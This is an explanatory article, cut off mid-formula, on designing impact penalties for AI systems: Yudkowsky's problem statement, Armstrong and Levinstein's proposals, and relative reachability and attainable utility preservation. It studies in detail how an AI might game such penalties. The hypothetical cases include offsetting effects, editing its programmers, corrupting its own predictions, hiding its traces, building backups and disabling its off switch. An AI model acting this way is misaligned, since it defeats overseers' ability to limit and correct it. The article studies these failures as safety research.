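# The safe impact measure problem: penalizing an AI's side effects without loopholes

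## What a safe impact measure must do, and why simple measures fail

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an AI's behaviour changes the world. AI safety researchers want such a rule because an AI given one task may change many other things along the way, and nobody knows how to list everything people would want it to leave alone. If the measure were reliable, designers could subtract it from the AI's task score, and the AI would then score best by finishing the task with little disturbance to anything else. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the search for a reliable measure as an open problem in *Safe impact measure* (2015), and Taylor and colleagues (2016) added impact measures to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's machine learning agenda. Yudkowsky's page appeared on Arbital, which shut down in 2017, and is now on LessWrong (*Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*).

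The running example in this literature is an AI whose users ask it to paint all the cars on Earth pink. They want pink cars and nothing else. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists ways this could go wrong. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The AI might paint everything in the world pink to be sure of covering anything that could count as a car. It might choose a poisonous paint because that paint is cheaper, or run over people standing between it and the cars. Or it might build microscopic machines that paint the cars and keep copying themselves after the last car is done.

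Designers could ban each of these and keep adding to the list. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) describes this approach and abandons it in favour of a general definition of low impact. The list fails because designers can only ban what they have thought of, and an AI that gains new abilities can affect things that were out of its reach when they wrote the list. The list is also hard to teach by example, because which changes count as "bad" or "important" depends on human values in all their detail, and no short rule covers them.

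The general remedy is to charge the AI for change as such:

value of a plan = task score − (penalty weight × distance from the baseline)

The baseline is the state of the world with which the AI's results are compared, such as the world in which the AI had done nothing. The penalty weight sets how heavily change counts against success. Yudkowsky's page *Low impact* illustrates the idea with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms multiply and fill a cauldron over and over, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. Under the formula, the penalty for the flood far outweighs the value of the extra certainty, so making one trip with a bucket scores higher.

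### Two conditions and a test

Whether the penalty works depends on how the designer measures the distance. Yudkowsky sets two conditions for a safe impact measure. It must capture every change to anything a human might care about, with no edge case in which a plan destroys a lot of value and still scores as low impact. It must also not raise so many false alarms that no plan scores as low impact. A measure can easily meet the first condition alone by returning an enormous number for every plan, or the second alone by returning zero for every plan.

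Yudkowsky had three uses in mind for an impact measure. The first is a low-impact AI, which pursues its task while keeping its other effects small. The second is an "oracle", an AI in a sealed box that answers questions and tries to affect the outside world only through its answers. In Stuart Armstrong's version, the oracle compares the world with one where a noise generator happened to produce the same message. The third is safe shutdown, in which an AI halts at the press of a button, without first building a subagent to stop people from switching it on again. A working measure would also define "abortable" plans, which people can stop halfway with little lasting effect. A plan that used self-copying paint machines, for example, would need a self-destruct switch that reached every copy.

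Because these uses involve very capable AIs, Yudkowsky sets a strict standard called the Omni Test. A measure passes if, even were the AI to suddenly gain perfect control over every particle in the universe, the measure would rate as high impact any plan that people would intuitively say has a large influence on the future. The test is meant to stop designers from relying on the AI being too weak to carry out plans that their measure misses.

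### Counting particles and adding up their movement

The most obvious measure is a count of the particles that the AI affects. It fails because every act affects all of them. Take one gram of matter on Earth and the Moon 384,000 kilometres away. Newton's law gives the acceleration that the gram imparts to the Moon:

a = Gm/r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.001) / (3.84 × 10⁸)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ m/s²

Yudkowsky estimates the Moon's acceleration at roughly 4 × 10⁻³¹ m/s². Starting from rest, the Moon would move about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres in a year at that rate, a fraction of the width of a proton. But a count of affected atoms ignores how much each one is affected, so it includes all of the Moon's atoms. Given time, any action, however small, also affects the atoms of distant galaxies, so painting a car by hand gets the same score as dismantling the planet.

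A measure that adds up how far the particles move would make the tug on the Moon negligible, but it would also give nearly every plan a very high score. This is because some systems, such as the weather, are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one later. A sneeze today rearranges the atmosphere some time from now, and the total movement of air molecules that results is huge.

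A measure that rates everything as equally dangerous would not make the AI cautious or keep it still, because every option would carry the same penalty. Suppose painting by brush earns a task score of 99 and self-copying machines earn 100, since they miss fewer cars. If both plans carry the maximum penalty of 1,000, their values are −901 and −900, and the AI picks the machines, exactly as it would have with no penalty. In a worse example from Yudkowsky, an AI that is going to disturb all the air in the atmosphere anyway might as well have the air end up somewhere useful, and steering a hurricane adds no further penalty.

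One patch is to count only the effects the AI can foresee. A lightning strike it aims at a target would count, but next year's hurricanes would not. Armstrong made some early suggestions along these lines. Yudkowsky worries that the patch confuses the world with the AI's knowledge of it, because releasing poison would seem fine as long as the AI could not tell who would get hurt.

A penalty can also grow so large in improbable scenarios that it dominates the AI's decisions. Yudkowsky recalls a whiteboard proposal for a penalty written as a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some imaginable universes. The penalty there would grow without limit, so an AI using it would spend all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties and never do the task. To avoid this, the penalty must not grow faster than probability shrinks as scenarios become more extreme.

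### Distance from a world in which the AI does nothing

Yudkowsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that these problems are solved and that we can measure the distance between any two outcomes, with sensible answers whether the AI models the world as atoms, quarks or chess pieces. The designer picks one course of action as "doing nothing" and makes the penalty proportional to the expected distance between the outcome of the AI's actions and the outcome of doing nothing. Now suppose users ask this AI to cure cancer.

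Curing cancer lowers the death rate, which moves the world away from the baseline. The AI can move it back by killing a corresponding number of people. This is offsetting, undoing or counterbalancing an effect to bring the world back towards the baseline, and under the formula it earns credit. The pink-car AI has its own version: it could alter people's brains so that nobody notices the colour, and everyone goes on behaving as they would have done. (Later researchers built small simulated worlds to test whether AIs offset in practice.)

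The baseline also rewards an AI for keeping the world on the course it would have taken without the AI. People's reactions to the AI count as changes, so it might edit its own programmers to make them act as they would have if it had done nothing. It might spread across galaxies to hold everything there to its expected course. Or it might build a weather-control system during its first task so that its actions during the second no longer disturb the weather. These are all enormous interventions, yet each reduces the measured distance. Even without intervening like this, an AI can have a measured impact close to zero, however big its job is, if a second AI would do the same job in its place, because the world would then turn out nearly the same if the first AI did nothing. Armstrong was the first to notice this.

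Even contrived plans like these matter, because the AI searches for the plan with the best score. Arbital's *By Tag*, an index of the site's pages, calls the general problem Goodhart's Curse: if V is what people value and U is a proxy for it, then optimizing hard for U seeks out cases where U − V is large, which are the errors. An impact penalty is a proxy for harm. Among millions of possible plans, some do more harm than their penalty reflects, and those plans rank higher than they should, even if the AI has no wish to do damage. If the designer closes one loophole, the next-best plan is likely to be a similar one that exploits another, and a more capable AI has more plans to choose from. Yudkowsky therefore treats "mild optimization" as a separate open problem. A plain low-impact AI would still push its impact as close to zero as it could, whatever odd results that brought, but its users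 want an AI that makes its impact reasonably small and then stops.

Testing may not reveal these problems in time. Early in training, an AI might have a simple model of its surroundings in which each action affects only a few things. A penalty like the particle count would then work well, because plans would receive different penalties and the AI would choose those with fewer side effects. Later the AI learns more physics, and in its new model every action affects everything within reach. Every plan then receives the maximum penalty, so the penalty no longer affects which one the AI chooses. Greater ability also leads the AI to consider improbable catastrophes for the first time and lets it offset its effects in new ways, such as the brain editing. These changes might come only after the AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down, so good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence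 about how a strong one with the same penalty will behave.

### Whether "big" is simpler than "bad"

A safe measure may still exist, because "big change" may be a much simpler idea than "bad change". Nobody can write down a plan's total effect on everything people care about, but there may be a simpler quantity that is always at least as large, something like the plan's effect on every large-scale process worth modelling. If so, keeping that quantity small also keeps the effect on what people care about small, and the designer never has to spell out human values.

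Yudkowsky supports this with a thought experiment about aliens whose minds and motives are nothing like ours, but who are working on the same problem for their own AIs. It seems easy to imagine them finding a measure that humans would also accept as safe. If so, "big" does not depend on what humans in particular care about.

This is thin evidence, since it rests on what is easy to imagine. It is also much better on the first condition than on the second. Aliens with no interest in oceans could still notice that an AI had boiled ours away. Letting the right plans through is harder, because some of the changes that follow from a task are the reason for doing it. Owners will notice that their cars are pink. People cured of cancer will notice that they are well, hospitals will lose income, and the population will rise. Users do not want an AI to prevent any of these changes.

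The natural fix, exempting whatever follows from completing the task, leaves a loophole. If the AI painted the cars with self-copying machines, the machines' further spread would also follow from completing the task and so be exempt. Exempting only the acceptable consequences would require teaching the AI human values, which the measure was supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky considers a more abstract rule, that perhaps the AI should be free to cause only the typical consequences of its task. Most ways of painting a car lead its owner to notice, while very few lead to a plague of tiny machines. But nobody has rigorously defined "most ways", and the rule fails when typical consequences are harmful. An AI told to shut down a nuclear power plant should try to release no radioactivity, even if shutdowns typically release some.

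Victoria Krakovna, who developed one of the main impact measures, has doubted that a measure can be entirely free of human values. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she gave the example of spilling a bucket of water into a pool. The spill is almost physically irreversible, since nobody will ever separate those molecules, but whether it matters depends on whether anyone had a use for that particular water.

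Yudkowsky allows that a more modest success is possible. For a given task, the list of welcome consequences may be short enough to write by hand, and the penalty could cover everything else. Or the measure might only rank a plan's effects by size, so that human operators could review the large ones before the AI acted. Both arrangements depend on human decisions, so an AI that plans across several tasks would gain by influencing the people who make them, for instance by getting them to approve consequences they should have refused.

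### Learning which changes people mind

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, objected in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Low impact* that if human judgment is needed somewhere, it could be used from the start. He called the list of forbidden effects a "straw alternative". A more realistic AI would predict whether a person, if asked, would call a change problematic, and would avoid the change if so. An AI that predicted badly would be unsure about many changes, so it could behave cautiously.

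Christiano's main argument is that such an AI gets the benefit of an impact measure without anyone having to define one. Suppose it can learn the simple idea of a big change but not the complicated idea of an important one, and that 1% of big changes are important. Then it should predict at least as well as if it gave every big change a 1% chance of being important. So if "big change" is as easy to learn as Yudkowsky hopes, a competent learner will learn and use it. Christiano added that learning has a better track record than working things out by hand and fits the way people already build AI systems.

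Language models have since strengthened part of this case, because they can often predict from a description which outcomes people would mind. It is harder to establish whether such judgments stay reliable when a clever planner optimizes against them. Christiano recognized this problem too, and said the main risk was the move from weak AIs with dumb plans to smarter ones whose plans are partly optimized to look low impact.

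Yudkowsky replied that the worry had always been that teaching an AI the whole category of things to avoid would fail, not that anyone would use a literal list. Part of the difficulty is that checking takes time. Suppose ten people can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day before they get sloppy, for a total of 440. If the AI flags the catastrophic step but ranks it as the thousandth most worrying item, the reviewers never reach it, and the step goes through if the AI is allowed to do anything at all. Christiano seemed to expect a few obvious things to check. Yudkowsky expected that any filter strict enough to catch the disasters would bury them in false positives, because an AI of limited ability would not know enough to tell them apart.

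The other part concerns understanding. An AI trained on labelled examples will have learned some generalization of "low impact", but its designers will not know which. Image-recognition networks can mistake certain patterns of static for objects. A learned sense of impact might fail in the same way the next time the AI's options expand, with its own planning process searching for plans that are wrongly classed as low impact. If low impact has a core that people can understand, they can check what the AI has learned against it. Without that, Yudkowsky wrote, "you can't possibly get away with building a powerful AGI you understand that poorly".

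Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree partly about the order of work. In comments on Yudkowsky's 2016 page, Christiano conceded that something like Yudkowsky's approach might make sense later, after researchers had turned the whole problem into one of learning and could see which parts were especially hard, but said that starting there seemed "weird".

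## Comparing the world with and without the AI: Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made most of the early attempts to turn this penalty into something an AI could compute. He observed that if a superintelligent AI is going to fill the universe with paperclips, its goal is the most important fact about the future, and it hardly matters who the next US president is. Conversely, he argued in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), if an AI has a low impact, people who don't know whether it exists can predict the future about as well as people who do. He tried out versions of the idea on LessWrong for three years, then wrote them up with Benjamin Levinstein, a colleague at Oxford, in a paper dated 2015 and posted in 2017. Yudkowsky's page *Low impact* describes Armstrong's suggestions as "mostly shot down", though better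 than staring blankly at the problem.

Armstrong and Levinstein write the penalized score as:

U = u − μR

Here u is the task score, R is the measured impact and μ is the penalty weight. The task score needs a ceiling, because if every paperclip added a point without limit, enough paperclips would outweigh any penalty. In Armstrong's 2012 example, the AI gets credit for its first thousand paperclips and nothing for any more. If u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the AI never gains by accepting a penalty μR above 1, however much it could build. The ceiling should also be easy to approach, so that extreme measures add very little to the score.

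### A wire that might fail

To calculate R, the AI compares the future it expects with the future it would expect if it had never started. Armstrong thought it risky to ask a running AI to imagine its own absence, so he based the comparison on a physical event. The start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal arrives, and not-X is the event that it is blocked and the AI stays off. The chance of not-X can be any value above zero, even one in a billion, because the probability of something given not-X does not depend on how likely not-X is.

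The AI also sits in a sealed room, which hides whether it is running. Otherwise, news that it was running would be enough to make the two futures differ. The penalty, rather than the room, is supposed to contain the AI.

Comparing the world with and without the AI is a form of the inaction baseline, so the AI still has an incentive to offset its effects. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, adds that undoing an old change can be especially harmful, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

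### Billions of coarse variables

The AI cannot compare the two futures one exact world at a time. A fully described world either contains the running AI or does not, so its probability is zero on one side of the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world by a long list of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They want millions or billions of these. Worlds that agree on every variable belong to the same cell, and R is the largest difference in any cell's probability:

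R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

where V is a complete set of values for the variables. Take a simple case with three cells and a penalty weight of 10:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | R | u | u − 10R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI off | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | | | |
| Careful plan | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Takeover | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | −7 |

The takeover does the task slightly better but forces the world into cell 3, and the penalty wipes out the gain.

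Nobody has to measure the variables, because the AI only estimates their probabilities. As a result, R also leaves out chaotic effects that the AI cannot foresee. If the AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits and this happens to swing an election, R does not count the effect, because the AI's forecast of the election was the same either way.

Effects that the AI does foresee are harder to handle. In the comments on the 2012 post, Yudkowsky raised the offsetting problem, using the example of an AI that uses nanotechnology on a massive scale. Christiano replied that the AI could always do nothing, so it would never choose a plan whose penalty exceeded the value of the task. The designers then only need a measure that reliably gives massive nanotechnology a penalty greater than that value.

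Another commenter, wedrifid, described a case in which even doing nothing has a large effect. People ask the AI whether a certain program ever halts. The AI sees that the answer proves a theorem, which leads to new physics and then to a new source of energy. Refusing to answer may be worse, since people would learn that the answer matters. Every option therefore carries a large penalty, which gives the AI a reason to intervene to reduce it. Christiano proposed counting only the first hour outside the box, burning the computer within that hour, and reading the answer afterwards. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added if the AI cared about one hour, produced a few bits and was then burned. Christiano answered that he had only been formalizing "stay in the box" and doubted that Armstrong's more general aim was possible.

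There is also a mathematical problem, because adding variables can weaken the measure. Armstrong and Levinstein expect it to get stronger, since the AI must satisfy all the constraints at once. But adding variables also multiplies the number of cells, and 300 yes-or-no variables give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of particles in the observable universe. A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows why this matters. Suppose there are N cells, and the world is equally likely to land in any cell of one half with the AI off, and in any cell of the other half with the AI on. Each cell then has probability 2/N in one case and 0 in the other, so R = 2/N. For a million cells, R is 0.000002, although the two futures have no outcome in common.

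This happens because R can never exceed the probability of the most likely cell. If an AI killed everyone, the Shanghai exchange would certainly stop reporting numbers. But if each cell also specifies the air pressure in a thousand cities, which would stay unpredictable, every cell is unlikely and R stays close to zero.

Adding up the differences across all the cells, as Armstrong did in 2012, would catch this case. But with a billion variables, shifts too small to matter individually can add up until two futures with only harmless differences look completely different. Naiff and Goel restate the measure as the expected size of the largest change in any single variable. The loss of a stock exchange would then register regardless of the weather, but designers would have to decide how to weigh different kinds of change against each other. The review repeats Armstrong's 2021 argument that this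 weighting can go badly wrong. If the AI's work tilts the Earth's balance very slightly, the planets may end up far from their expected orbits in a billion years, and a measure based on displaced mass would treat killing every human as trivial by comparison.

### Goals, traces and shapes

Armstrong and Levinstein offer three alternatives to coarse variables. One is to take a large set of goals and check how much the AI's presence changes the expected success of each:

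R = max |E(u′ | S and X) − E(u′ | S and not-X)|

Here u′ is any goal in the set, and S is any collection of background facts that the AI might be given. Designers would try to include everything people may care about, perhaps with an AI's help, and add many other goals in case they had missed something. They would leave out goals that refer directly to whether the AI is on. This brings the measure closer to what matters, but it requires a rough idea of human values and a common scale for the goals. Taking the maximum over all collections of facts also risks counting chaotic effects again, because the apricots do decide the election if the facts include how everyone else will vote.

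Another approach defines low impact as leaving no trace. A nineteenth-century Londoner who left no evidence of having existed probably changed very little. Armstrong developed the idea in *Reduced impact AI: no back channels* (2013). In his proposal, the AI estimates what a far more powerful version of itself would conclude from noisy data about the world 50 years from now. The more powerful version compares how probable the data are if the AI ran with how probable they are if it did not. A ratio near 1 means the data contain almost no evidence of whether the AI ran.

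An ideal detector with all the data might always find some evidence of the AI, so in the later paper the detector receives a growing random sample. R is the fraction of the data it needs before one explanation becomes ten times as probable as the other. The printed formula, u − μR, has the wrong sign because it penalizes a careful AI more than a reckless one. A reckless AI might be detected after 0.1% of the data (R = 0.001) and a careful one only after 90% (R = 0.9). Designers would have to reverse the penalty, for instance by replacing R with 1 − R. The 2013 version had the sign right because its penalty was the ratio of the two probabilities, which grows with the evidence for the AI.

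Even with the right sign, the measure rewards an AI for covering up its effects. One commenter on the 2013 post suggested that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. Armstrong replied that it would have to recreate human societies with false memories and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. The commenter then proposed letting an approaching comet break up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe. Armstrong called this "an interesting thought" and agreed that checking a long stretch of the future would be safer than checking one moment.

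The remaining option compares only the overall shape of the two probability distributions, ignoring which worlds the probabilities belong to. A powerful AI should make the distribution less spread out. The standard way to compare distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It fails here because some worlds have probability zero in one distribution but not the other, which makes the result infinite whatever the AI does. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded alternatives but don't work one out. They also acknowledge that an AI might produce a distribution with the right shape but make the wrong worlds likely. In the three-cell example, changing the probabilities from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 keeps the same set of numbers but makes cell 3 the most likely outcome, and cell 3 could be a disaster.

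All these measures depend on the AI's own predictions, so the AI could lower its penalty by corrupting them. A commenter on Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) described an AI that edits its prediction module to return zero for everything and then does as it likes. Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI committed to low impact would want to preserve that commitment, but they do not find this fully reassuring.

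### Letting useful work through

Even if one of the measures worked, designers would still need to get the AI to do something. The most direct method is to start with a very high μ, so that the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI acts. This is easy in the three-cell example, because the careful plan scores best for any μ between about 0.13 and 90. But news that the AI had done anything at all might affect later AI research, economic policy and even philosophy. If this raised the careful plan's R from 0.01 to 0.75, a takeover would become better than doing nothing once μ fell below 1.25, while the careful plan would do so only below 1.2. The takeover would already score higher by then and would stay ahead at every lower μ, so the AI would go straight from doing nothing to taking over.

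Designers may also fail to notice that they have lowered μ too far, since, as Naiff and Goel point out, the AI may foresee harms that the designers don't. An AI that expects them to keep lowering μ has a reason to wait instead of acting.

Armstrong's second method is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty. Suppose a comet is heading for Earth and people need coordinates to aim a laser at it. Saving the planet is a huge impact, so the AI would refuse. If O is the message, the AI can instead compare the two futures on the assumption that O appeared in both:

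R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | not-X, O)|

In the world where Armstrong's oracle is off, a noise generator would have to type the message by luck. For a one-kilobyte message, the chance of that is about 1 in 10²⁴⁶⁶. Daniel Dewey objected that any sensible reasoner who saw such a message would sooner conclude that something else, such as a cosmic ray, had switched the AI on. Armstrong's fix was to specify that the noise produced the message. The AI is then penalized for anything it does by other routes, but not for the message itself, which can be dangerous when it comes from a superintelligence. Armstrong said that the output channel becomes the only unsafe part of the system.

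To limit what the message can do, the designers can exempt a later announcement of success instead. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and if the AI is off, a random selector picks one. After a year, people announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others. Without the AI, this happens 1 time in 1,000. The AI must now make the world in which its advice succeeds resemble the world in which a random pick succeeded, so it cannot cause other large effects along with giving good advice. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump". It only helps with results that people had a fair chance of getting anyway, so it cannot be used to get an invention that nobody could find by chance. The condition also doesn't restrict what the AI may do when its advice fails.

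One ingenious method splits a task between two AIs. In *High impact from low impact* (2015), an asteroid threatens Earth, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each supply one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Alice acts as if Bob were off. In that case the laser would miss, so giving the correct x-coordinate would change almost nothing, and she gives it. Bob does the same with the y-coordinate, and the laser hits. Neither AI needs to believe that the other is off, because *Utility vs Probability* (2015) shows that if designers reduce how much an AI cares about outcomes in which some event happens, it behaves exactly as if the event were less likely.

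Alice plans for a world that is about to end, so she can disregard harm that would come later. One commenter imagined her running a Ponzi scheme to buy computing power and recruiting only investors who would not want their money back before the asteroid struck, so that by her calculation nobody would lose anything. Vanessa Kosoy raised a different worry when Armstrong (2017) announced the write-up in *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. A safe mathematics oracle could solve the problem if people already have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, but if the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" coordinate might affect the world in a way nobody intended.

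In *High impact from low impact, continued*, Armstrong identified what he called a critical flaw in his own proposal. Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on. Her penalty covers only the case where Bob is off, but in reality he is on. The split also fails if Alice and Bob can see each other, because each must then act as if the other were not there.

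Armstrong tried to repair this in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015) by making the AI use only concepts that don't depend on whether the other AI is on. This would ban a rule like "nothing happens if Bob is off, and a nuclear war starts if he is on". One of the tests allowed an event's probability to change by up to a factor of 100, which is far too much for nuclear war, as came up in the discussion under the post. He wrote that he was not sure the idea was sound.

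### The backup AI

In the asteroid plan, designers want two AIs to have a large effect that neither counts. The same thing can happen unintentionally if two AIs share a job and each is the other's backup. Each then rates its own impact as almost nothing, however large their joint effect is. An AI could also create this situation for itself by building a backup during one task so that its impact looks small in the next.

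The designers can act as the backup, because if the wire fails they will probably notice and press the switch again. The future without the AI then contains the AI slightly later, and R compares two nearly identical worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein mention this in a footnote and suggest adapting a method from *Acausal trade barriers* (2015), which subtracts from an AI's score the score it would have expected if it had never started. They leave the details for later.

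For groups of AIs, Armstrong and Levinstein's patch is to make each one indifferent to whether the others exist and what they produce. An AI that acts as if its backup were off can no longer assume that the job will get done without it, so it counts the full effect. But the same indifference let Alice and Bob fire the laser. It makes each AI count the impact of a job that either could do alone, but miss the impact of a job that needs both. Without indifference, each AI misses the first kind of impact and counts the second. Armstrong and Levinstein do not discuss this trade-off, but they do not claim to have solved the general problem either. They call indifference a patch for one particular issue and say that a proof that no further issues remain would be very useful, because people who keep patching an idea stop once they can think of no more ways for it to fail, and it may still be unsafe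 at that point.

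## Measuring lost and gained options: relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Armstrong and Levinstein's main measure depends on which features of the world designers choose to track. From 2018, researchers tried measuring impact by how much an action changes what the AI can do afterwards. Breaking a vase has an impact under this measure because the AI can no longer reach any state where the vase is intact. Programmers can compute the measure in a small simulated world, so they could test whether AIs actually offset their own effects or interfere with other people's.

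These tests use reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each time step the world is in some state. The agent takes an action, which may change the state, and receives a reward, a number that scores its progress on the task. The value of a state is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from there on, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. A value function gives this number for every state. Most of the test worlds are gridworlds, small boards on which the agent moves one square at a time.

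Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact penalty into two parts that designers can choose separately:

total reward = r − β × d(s; s′)

This has the same form as Armstrong and Levinstein's u − μR, with r for the task reward and β for the penalty weight, but it applies at every time step. The deviation measure d specifies how far the current state s is from the baseline state s′. The weight lets the agent cause the changes its task requires. An agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a few extra steps, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however large the reward for it. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a few steps by breaking the vase, but not the reward for the omelette.

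### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it can give an agent an incentive to interfere, meaning to stop changes it did not cause. Suppose a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant carries a dish towards a hungry diner, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. If the diner eats the sushi, every state that contains it becomes unreachable, and the agent is penalized for the loss although it did nothing to cause it. The agent therefore knocks the dish off the belt. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) encountered the same incentive in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* when they tried rewarding agents for staying able to complete possible future tasks.

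The inaction baseline removes the incentive, since the diner also eats the sushi in a world where the agent does nothing. (In Krakovna's version, unlike Armstrong's, the agent does start, but it does nothing at every step, an action called a no-op.) But this baseline can lead to offsetting. Suppose a vase will fall off the end of a belt and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. After collecting its reward, the agent can stop the penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

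*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares the result of its latest action with the result of doing nothing instead. It is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it collects the reward. From then on, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no further penalty for leaving it alone.

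On its own, this comparison misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. An inaction rollout fixes this. The agent simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state, then compares the results. The vase breaks in only one of the simulations, so the agent receives a penalty for putting it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later time, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later steps, with less weight on distant ones. Both methods need a model that predicts what will happen if the agent does nothing.

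### Counting the states still in reach

For the deviation measure, an obvious choice is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. R is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90. With γ = 1, the number of steps does not matter, and R is the highest probability of ever arriving. The unreachability measure is then:

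UR = 1 − R(s; s′)

Without discounting, UR penalizes only changes that the agent might be unable to undo. But any change it certainly cannot undo scores the maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability (RR) counts how many states the agent has made harder to reach, and by how much:

RR = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every possible state x, and |S| is the number of states. The zero stops gains from cancelling losses. Empowerment, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its future, lacks this protection, so an agent could destroy one object, replace it with another and have as much control as before.

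The following calculation is not in the paper, although its appendix works through a case with two vases and gets the same answer for breaking one. Suppose there are n vases, the agent can break any of them independently, and nobody can repair them. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations of whole and broken vases, and all are reachable at the start. After the agent breaks k vases, only the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations in which those k are broken remain. With no discounting:

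RR = (2ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ) / 2ⁿ = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ

| Vases broken | RR | UR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 1 |

So RR's penalty does grow with the damage, but each vase adds half as much as the one before. An agent that has broken ten vases can break ninety more for a total extra penalty of less than 0.001. The stepwise baseline does not help, because the tenth vase still removes only 2⁻¹⁰ of all the states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states differently and learning the weights from human feedback. That might correct the imbalance, but the measure would then depend on human judgments.

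### Measuring goals instead of states

RR also requires computing how reachable every state is from every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses goals instead of states. It penalizes changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary rewards, which are goals other than its task. Turner and colleagues, who proposed AUP, give the example of a factory robot whose designers have specified its task wrongly. If the robot breaks expensive equipment, correcting its task afterward won't undo the damage. But broken equipment also hinders many other goals, so a robot that stays able to pursue a wide range of goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it.

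Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could expect under auxiliary reward i if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty compares the action with a no-op:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Dividing the penalty by the scale keeps the result the same if every auxiliary reward is doubled. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing, and an action changes them to 7 and 8. The penalty is 3 + 2 = 5 and the scale is 16. With λ = 0.67, the reward for the action falls by 0.67 × 5/16, or about 0.21.

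RR is close to the special case of AUP that has a separate auxiliary reward for reaching each state and counts only losses.

AUP penalizes an agent for becoming more capable, as it does here for the second goal, to discourage it from disabling its off switch. An agent that has been shut down cannot pursue any goal, so all its auxiliary values are zero. If the agent expects someone to switch it off, disabling the switch raises all of those values. A penalty on losses alone would not cover this increase, so the agent could disable the switch without penalty and keep earning its task reward. AUP also penalizes an agent for shutting itself down when nobody else was going to, because that lowers every value.

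Krakovna and colleagues confirmed the difference in a gridworld with an off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, under both RR and AUP's measure, while agents penalized for gains as well left it alone. The result depends on how shutdown works, and it did not hold in a gridworld where interruption leaves the agent stuck in place instead of ending the run. Penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to make improvements that people want, since many of them open up new options. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, later used an extension of AUP as one of five components in an agent design with proofs about how the agent behaves towards its off switch.

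The scaling has a useful consequence for the choice of λ. In most of Turner's test worlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, as a single run of the task is known. The agent can do nothing after that, so every auxiliary value drops to zero. The penalty is then the sum of the values it would have had after a no-op, which is exactly the scale, and the ratio is 1. Finishing is therefore worth:

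1 − λ

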